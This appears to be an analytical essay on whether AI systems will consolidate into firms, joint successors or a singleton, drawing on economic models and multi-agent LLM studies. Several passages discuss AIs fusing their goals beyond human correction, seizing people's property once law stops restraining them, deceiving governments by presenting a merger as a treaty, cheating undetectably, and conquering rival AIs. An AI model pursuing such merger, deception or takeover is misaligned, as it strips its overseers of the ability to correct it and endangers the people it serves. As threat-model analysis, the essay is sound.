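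The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of the means of production, there would be no market prices for machines and other capital goods, so a planner couldn't tell which uses of them were worthwhile. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers this explanation of the limits of firms to Williamson's. A company can usually check its internal prices against an outside market, but a singleton would have no outside market. Its divisions could bid honestly for resources on behalf of the shared goal, which might produce usable prices. But they would still need to know how much each resource would contribute to that goal, and Hayek thought nobody could collect that information in one place.

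### When central ownership wins

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built Hayek's argument into a model of common ownership with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchise and the people who run its two cafés. Each of the three can invest effort that no contract can specify. Whoever owns a café has residual control rights over it, which strengthens the owner's bargaining position when the three divide the proceeds.

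Two numbers determine the result. The coordination gain λ is how many times more a manager's investment is worth when headquarters can use both cafés together instead of one. The investment also has some value with just one café and headquarters' help, and the autonomy share α is the fraction of that value the manager could get without headquarters.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The two managers can't produce anything jointly without headquarters, so a manager contributes only what she can earn alone in the three of the six orders where she joins before headquarters. In one other order, she joins when only headquarters is present, and in the remaining two she joins last.

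Suppose an extra unit of her investment adds 12 when she works with headquarters and one café, and α is 0.2, so it adds 2.4 when she works alone. If she owns her café, she receives one sixth of 12 plus half of 2.4, or 3.2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she receives nothing for working alone, but the unit adds 12λ when she works with headquarters. She receives one sixth of this, or 2λ, which is more than 3.2 if λ is above 1.6. She also receives a third of what the unit adds when all three work together, which is the same under either arrangement.

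In general, her incentive to invest is stronger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central ownership always produces more in total above this threshold. It may also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' investment matters enough.

The result reverses if the managers' local knowledge can't be transferred. Suppose a café is worthless without someone who knows the neighbourhood. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café while it works with only the first manager, because it lacks the second manager's knowledge. The 12λ falls back to 12, so she receives 2 under central ownership and still receives 3.2 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore always better, however valuable coordination would be if the knowledge could be transferred.

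Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a second limit, which is how much headquarters can process. With *N* managers who are alike, and a headquarters that can coordinate only *K* of their assets, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 1.24 if headquarters can handle all ten assets and about 2.49 if it can handle only five. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can read more at once and look up what they need in large databases. They also expect it to turn more local knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

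The model applies only partly to a joint successor. α matters because managers bargain for themselves, so the 3α disappears if everyone has the same goal. The processing limit would remain but do less damage. In the model, an asset that headquarters owns but can't process yields no gain from coordination, and the asset's manager has little reason to invest in it. A successor could leave that asset to a local part that shares its goal, and would lose only the extra gain from coordination.

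### The evidence for centralisation

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest evidence comes from two retailers where better information technology moved decisions from shops to headquarters. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. A co-founder said the store manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. From 1987, Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

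The other evidence is about company size. Single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

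These trends fit the theory, but growing companies may still delegate many decisions, and a large retailer can gain market share for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing or a well-known brand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends don't necessarily predict the effects of more powerful AI. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an early attempt to let a language model run a shop, the model failed to make a profit and made some absurd decisions.

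They also list forces that could keep decisions local:

- **Knowledge that resists recording.** People may still be better at reading a face or handling objects, and at rare cases with little data, such as unusual medical scans. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves.
- **Delay.** Signals can't travel faster than light. A Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth, and a trading program near the exchange reacts sooner than one far away.
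- **Events nobody foresaw.** Contracts between machines will have gaps too, so separate AI agents may need residual control rights to deal with them.
- **Law and preference.** Competition and privacy rules can prevent centralisation, licensing rules may require a human pilot or doctor, and people may want a human judge whatever the machines can do.

Communication delay would affect a joint successor as much as any other agent. The successor could put a copy of itself on Mars and let the copy decide, but the two would learn different things between messages. They would have to reconcile these differences and perhaps check that their goals still matched. Gaps in contracts matter much less inside a successor, because its parts would try to fill them in ways that serve their shared goal.

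### Teams of language models with one task

Researchers can assign every language model in a team the same task, so these teams provide some direct evidence about coordination between agents whose aims don't conflict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which such teams often failed to beat a well-designed single agent and were sometimes less accurate.

In one of these studies, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators examined 150 records of agents working together and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not knowing when to stop. Others came from agents checking their work badly or not at all. A third group arose between the agents, which withheld information that others needed, ignored what they were told, or failed to ask when something was unclear. These agents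 had no separate interests to protect, unlike a company manager who might withhold information to protect her position.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using four sets of tasks and models from three families while keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. When the computing budget is fixed, a team has less left for the task because it uses some on messages.

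How the team was organised also mattered. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently, but only 4.4 times when a coordinator could catch some of them. When agents had to search the web, though, a team without a coordinator did 9.2% better than a single agent, while a coordinated team did only 0.2% better. Central direction helped with work that agents could divide in advance, which fits the view of Hayek's critics, but Hayek's own view fits the tasks where agents had to react to what they found, because local discretion helped there.

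*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on more than 600 tasks from 12 software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the two features could conflict if the agents didn't coordinate. On average, success rates were 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. The agents sent vague, badly timed or inaccurate messages. Even when they communicated well, they sometimes broke their commitments or misunderstood their partner's plans.

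Hanson's claim therefore holds for these systems, since agents with the same task can coordinate badly. The results are less informative about how a joint successor would perform. The agents were 2025 models not trained mainly for teamwork, and later models may coordinate better. Two agents given the same instructions may also have different goals, and one that breaks a commitment might be confused or might be trying to complete only its own part.

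The single agent in these comparisons is arguably more like a joint successor than the team is, because it has all the information in one place and doesn't need to send messages. If so, the experiments support merging. But the tasks were small enough for one agent to handle alone, and running everything that two powerful AIs own would not be.

The coordination costs that remain after a merger depend largely on how the successor is built. *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes a group of separately trained AIs that work together from a single AI whose modules developers train together on one objective. Modules trained together should cooperate more efficiently, just as a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Separately trained agents also have trouble learning as a team. When one agent tries a new skill, it may disrupt the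 others at first, and the agent then learns from the team's lower reward to stop trying.

A group can also reorganise itself more easily than a single AI can rearrange its modules. Its members may be easier to inspect, since they must communicate in a common language, while modules trained together may develop their own ways of communicating. Alice and Bob could reduce their successor's communication costs by training it as a single system, but they might find it harder to verify what it wants.

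## What the theory predicts about consolidation among AI systems

A prediction that AI systems will consolidate could mean that fewer companies will own the systems in use, that copies of one model will do more of the work, or that agents with different goals will merge into a joint successor. The first two could happen without any agents combining their goals.

### Owners, models and goals

In February 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models. But a transfer of shares doesn't change a model's weights, so the sale left any goals Grok had unchanged and didn't combine them with another agent's.

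Copies of a model can also spread without any change in who owns what. In an industry of 100 companies, each run largely by AI agents, 90 might rent copies of one model and 10 might rent copies of another. The industry would then have 100 owners, two models and probably about 100 sets of goals, because each copy works for the company that rents it. Two copies of the same model may negotiate against each other, one for a buyer and one for a seller.

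If one investor bought all 100 companies and told every agent to maximise the companies' joint profit, the industry would have one owner and one goal. This still wouldn't be value fusion, because the investor would have imposed the goal without the agents bargaining over it.

Separate agents can also behave alike without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh warn that if many firms use copies of one agent, the copies may make the same mistakes at the same time. They note that automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They also cite research in which independent pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level in experiments and in real markets. An observer who saw only the prices might think the sellers had merged.

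*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) suggests that AIs might exchange weights or internal representations directly, much as bacteria swap genes, and so become more alike. Engineers already average the weights of separately trained models to combine their skills. Averaging resembles merging, but the models don't agree on terms or hand over any resources.

### How AI could favour markets and smaller firms

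Much of the cost of using a market comes from human work, such as finding sellers, negotiating and checking that the other side complies. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do this work very cheaply. An agent can compare thousands of offers and hold many negotiations at once. It can also start early because its time costs so little, as in their example of an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

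If buying from others becomes cheap enough, a company has less reason to do things itself. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that firms will shrink. They also describe how cheap agents could make markets work worse. Job applicants who use AI can flood employers with applications, and sellers may find new ways to obscure their prices. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it mostly didn't.

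The suppliers of agents could become concentrated even if the firms that use them don't. Training a large general-purpose model has a high fixed cost. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent providers will have to build their own models. If they do, the market for agents will probably be about as concentrated as the market for models.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make a more specific prediction based on the cost of getting separate suppliers' systems to work together. If every pair needs its own connection, ten suppliers need 45 connections and 100 suppliers need 4,950. With a shared protocol, each supplier connects once, so 100 suppliers need only 100 connections, and combining the work of many small specialists becomes affordable.

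Someone still has to check the results. In their model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs

*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²

where *b* and *d* are constants. The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately, and it grows slowly if γ is below 1 because the same tests can serve many suppliers. The second is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results are consistent with one another, and *q* measures how much the task depends on this. Take *b* and *d* as 1 and γ as 0.5. If *q* is 0, going from four suppliers to 16 raises the cost only from 2 to 4. If *q* is 0.5, it raises the cost from 10 to 132.

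Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect markets of specialists to do well in work such as research and analysis, where people can review each piece separately. They don't expect this in financial settlement, where all the records have to agree.

AI can lower the cost of both running a large firm and using the market, and Klein and Wieczorek argue that the net effect depends on how fast knowledge changes. In law, medicine and software, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients, while a large firm must pay it in every field it covers. They predict that firms in such fields will break up, while firms in logistics, manufacturing and other stable fields will grow. They also expect a few very large companies to run the shared protocols.

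They have not tested the model on data, and they disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. The argument about specialists also applies less to a joint successor than to an ordinary firm, because a successor that controlled much of the economy could use one specialised part of itself everywhere and so spread the cost of updating it as widely as an outside specialist could.

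### How AI could favour larger units

Hadfield and Koh return to Coase's question of why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. They think the obstacles to such a firm may come from human limits that AI agents don't share. People can pass on only so much information in a day, and most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers could in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk.

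A large firm's agents might also learn faster. Their work produces data that the firm can use to improve them, and the firm can copy each improvement to every agent. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time an agent's accumulated experience doubles. If eight equal companies learn separately, each has an eighth of the experience that a combined company would have. The combined company is three doublings ahead, so its costs are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of theirs.

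The eight companies could get the same saving without merging if they all rented one model and let its developer learn from all their data. They might refuse, because each company's data would help its rivals. If they agreed, one model would do the work for all eight companies, which would stay separate.

Learning can favour merging even when the parts of a firm do different things. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) considers divisions whose conditions are uncertain but related. A merger helps because headquarters can use what it learns about one division to better predict conditions in the other. For example, if two divisions face normally distributed demand with a correlation of 0.8, knowing demand in one reduces the variance of demand in the other by 64%. The paper notes that if a merger made it harder for divisions to coordinate with headquarters, this would favour decentralisation.

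In his 2019 post on economies of scale, Dai applied his argument about shared goals to a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. He expected such companies to grow much larger than today's. He also thought some countries might foresee this, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI that served a leader or a small group. Those countries could then out-compete countries that did not.

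This kind of growth avoids two of the hardest problems of value fusion. Nobody has to find or combine utility functions, and the copies can all remain open to correction by the same person. The company's rivals don't have to agree to it, because the company can take their customers.

The advantage depends on the copies wanting what the chief executive wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might find ways to cheat that people can't detect. A company that had to keep checking thousands of copies would lose some of the advantage.

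### How a gradual change could have a sudden effect

*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models how internet conglomerates grew through acquisitions over the previous twenty years. In the model, firms compete using scarce capabilities that are valuable in several markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split them by spinning off a new firm, or acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. An industry structure is stable if none of these moves would be profitable. As more markets come to value the same capabilities, the largest firm can suddenly become much bigger.

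Hadfield and Koh apply this model, which Koh helped develop, to AI. They expect that as AI lowers the cost of running an organisation, the economy will shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

As a simpler example, suppose there are 1,000 firms, with a line between two of them whenever the gain from combining their capabilities exceeds the cost of running them together. As that cost falls, more lines appear. If the lines are random and each firm has 0.5 of them on average, the largest connected group usually has no more than a few dozen firms. At an average of 1.5, the largest group has about 580. The change begins when the average passes 1, because small groups then start to join into a very large group.

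If firms merged wherever a line connected them, a small further fall in costs could produce a giant firm. The example leaves out Coase's point that a larger firm costs more to run, and that added cost might stop the giant from forming.

### Which cost falls faster

The lines in that example depend on the cost of using the market as well as the cost of running a firm. Suppose that, besides the cost of the work, a company pays 10 to arrange a service through the market or 12 to organise it internally, so it uses the market. If AI cuts the market cost by half and the internal cost by three quarters, the costs become 5 and 3, and the company brings the work in-house. If the internal cost falls by the same amount but the market cost falls by 80%, the costs become 2 and 3, and the company keeps buying. The two predictions about firm size therefore differ mainly on how far each cost will fall.

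The case for merging also depends on how many deals are made. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents for many things they would not otherwise have attempted. If Alice and Bob make one deal a year at a cost of 2, and AI cuts the cost per deal to 0.2 but leads them to make 20 deals a year, their total cost rises from 2 to 4. Cheaper deals could therefore strengthen the case for merging, unless a successor's own costs rose just as much.

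There is little evidence yet on which cost is falling faster. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare to future research. Klein and Wieczorek offer only anecdotes, such as tools that connect easily through a shared protocol. The coding agents did worse in pairs than alone, which suggests that the cost of coordinating a team of AIs was still high in early 2026, but this may change quickly.

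Even if internal costs fall faster, value fusion may not follow. A company can benefit from lower internal coordination costs by running more copies of an AI that already serves it. Fusion also requires designing and verifying a successor, and is attractive mainly when two agents with different goals already exist and neither can easily replace the other.

### From two AIs to a singleton

Dai went directly from the claim that two AIs would gain by merging to the suggestion that any society of AIs may merge into a singleton. Several further things have to be true:

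1. Some AIs gain enough from merging to cover the one-off cost.
2. They can verify a successor and agree on its bargaining weights.
3. The successor can still gain by merging with others, however large it has become.
4. No AI does better by staying out while the others merge.
5. Nobody outside the merger can stop it.

The fourth condition can fail even if a complete merger would benefit every AI. Suppose three AIs sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number sold. If each decides for itself how much to sell, each sells 25 and earns 625. If two of them merge and compete with the third, each side earns about 1,111. The two that merged get about 556 each, which is less than they earned separately, while the third AI earns more.

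If all three merged, they would earn 2,500, or about 833 each. But an AI that expected the other two to merge anyway would rather stay out and earn 1,111. They could solve this by signing a single agreement that fails if any of them refuses, since an AI that refused would then get only 625. Two of them alone could also gain from merging if it saved them enough on contracts. In this example, the three-way merger benefits the AIs at their customers' expense by raising the price from 25 to 50, so governments would have a reason to stop it.

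Dai thought merging might stop at two blocs if minds need a third party to enforce a merger. It might also stop at three. If two of three equally strong groups wanted to merge, the third would have to help create a rival twice its own strength by enforcing the merger, so it might refuse or ask to join.

AIs that can build a successor under joint supervision would avoid both problems, because they don't need a third party. Two lasting blocs would therefore suggest that their members could not reliably verify a successor themselves.

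### Other ways to reach a singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a world with several superintelligent systems could later become a singleton. One system might gain a decisive advantage from another leap in technology. Groups of copies with the same goals might grow through economies of scale, much as in Dai's 2019 argument. Rival powers might also unite by treaty, which would let them avoid wars and arms races and cooperate in using the resources of space.

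The parties to a treaty can keep their own goals and agree only on rules and an enforcer, so a treaty doesn't require value fusion. *freeing thucydides* suggests giving the enforcement to an AI. Rival powers have never had a global institution they would trust with enough force to bind them all. An AI that controlled weapons might be able to guarantee that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. The plan would work only if the powers' AIs could construct such a deal and people trusted them to do so. It could fail if governments didn't allow their AIs to bargain.

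If no power could resist the enforcer, the result might count as a singleton even though no agents had merged. Bostrom notes that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that the resulting losses could be larger or smaller than the gains from better coordination. The parties to a treaty would still have reasons to look for loopholes, as agents that keep contracts do.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design an AI that replaces them both. Their governments accept the new AI as a way to keep the peace, but the AIs that designed it don't share their governments' goals. The story illustrates how AIs could present value fusion to people as a treaty, but it isn't evidence that any AI could or would do this.

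A singleton could also form by conquest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the time the first powerful AI needs to prepare an attack with how far the second AI is behind it and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

In one example, the attack time averages 6, the lag 60 and the defence time 3, and the first AI is almost certain to win. If the averages are 30, 15 and 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3%. The time an AI takes to become powerful doesn't matter in the basic model, because it is the same for both AIs and cancels out.

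The model assumes that an AI will attack if it can. But the same comparison could affect the terms of a voluntary merger, because it determines what each AI can expect without a deal. An AI that is almost certain to lose has little to bargain with. If either could win, or if fighting would destroy a lot, both have more to gain from merging. They still have to agree before the leader is ready to attack.

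Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several competing AIs would probably be safer for people than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single AI is safe only one time in ten, while a large population would include some that share them. They accept that long wars between AIs might still harm people. Voluntary merging could prevent these wars, and the merged AI might keep some of the friendly AIs' goals, depending on those AIs' bargaining weights.

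A singleton would also make many economic predictions irrelevant. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that wealth and capital ownership mean little if one agent controls everything. Predictions about firm size assume that separate owners remain.

### Whether people would see it coming

The researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that the ability to coordinate will improve gradually and will differ between AIs. If so, control will concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm before it became extreme and act to reverse the concentration. He also expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, so people won't have to deal with a perfectly united group of AIs while still in charge.

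Critics replied that gradual improvement doesn't prevent sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. In addition, the model of Chen and colleagues suggests that a gradual change in costs can produce a sudden change in the size of the largest unit. People who watched only that size might see little change until shortly before the jump. Tracking the costs themselves, such as how reliably AIs can verify each other and how much they spend on enforcing contracts, would give an earlier warning.

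Barnett's argument is more persuasive for mergers that need human approval or physical resources that take time to transfer than for mergers of software that can change hands quickly. People can correct a merger only if the resulting system allows it.

### Whether AIs would still need law

Barnett also argued that law, compromise and trade tend to emerge wherever agents have different values and unequal power, because agents usually lose less by following the law than by going to war. Some AIs might coordinate better with one another than with people, but he thought this would not necessarily bring down the legal system.

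Hanson had earlier suggested that people should rely on law more than on shared values. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes a passage in which he compared the arrival of highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the country to respect property rights. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, people could live well on what they owned.

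Suppose a group of AIs could gain 5 by seizing people's property, but doing so would damage a legal system that saves the AIs 20 in disputes with each other. They would leave the property alone. Dai replied to Hanson that AIs that had merged their utility functions would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. The saving of 20 would then no longer deter them from seizing property, and people would have to rely on their own power or on the merged AI's goals for protection. Dai concluded that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile if AIs could coordinate in this way.

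His answer works only if the merger is nearly complete. Two blocs would still need rules for dealing with each other, and so would AIs that can't merge because people keep the right to change them. But even AIs that needed law might protect each other's property but not people's. Hanson's argument depends on people and AIs sharing the same laws, and AIs might be able to write separate ones for themselves.

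AI agents don't yet have much law of their own to rely on. Hadfield and Koh note that there is no system for registering them, although courts and credit agencies need to know who someone is. One option is to register each agent to a person or company liable for what the agent does. Another is to let agents own assets and be sued in their own names, as corporations can.

Hadfield and Koh also cite a 2025 result by the economist Harry Pei that if agents can manipulate the records of their past behaviour, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived agents but can survive among shorter-lived ones. Software can last indefinitely, so AI agents may find it hard to trade on reputation unless someone else keeps the records. Better registration and record-keeping would reduce the need to merge.

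### Conditions that favour trade or fusion

Company acquisitions and the spread of one model are poor evidence for value fusion. The most useful evidence would come from agents with different goals that are free to trade or to build a joint successor. Some of the conditions below can favor merging while others favor trade. For example, two AIs may deal with each other constantly but have no way to verify a successor.

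| Condition | When it favours trade | When it favours fusion | What observation would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of dealings | Dealings are rare, or frequent dealings let informal promises hold | Dealings are frequent and each still needs costly bargaining or enforcement | Total spending on contracts between the same agents rises even as each contract gets cheaper |
| Verifiability of goals | Agents can verify that a partner keeps its contracts, but not all of its goals | Agents can verify all of a successor's goals | Auditors can rule out unwanted goals in a model, as well as find ones that researchers have planted |
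| Specific investments | Agents can reuse their investments with other partners, or contracts cover them | Investments are worth little with anyone else and contracts can't protect them | Agents avoid adapting to a single partner, or get worse terms once they have done so |
| Speed of power shifts | Power shifts slowly, or a stronger party can enforce agreements | Power will soon shift sharply, but there is still time to merge | A weakening agent rejects promises about the future but accepts an immediate transfer of control to a joint successor |
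| Transferability of knowledge | Useful knowledge stays with separate agents, which can sell its results easily | Agents can transfer their knowledge, and a shared goal makes them willing to reveal it | A central system matches local specialists once it has their data, and separate agents refuse to share that data |
| Reversibility | A mistaken merger would be permanent, or human overseers can't agree on who may correct the successor | Agents can test a merger and safely undo it | A trial successor gives back its resources on request, even when its own objective favours keeping them |
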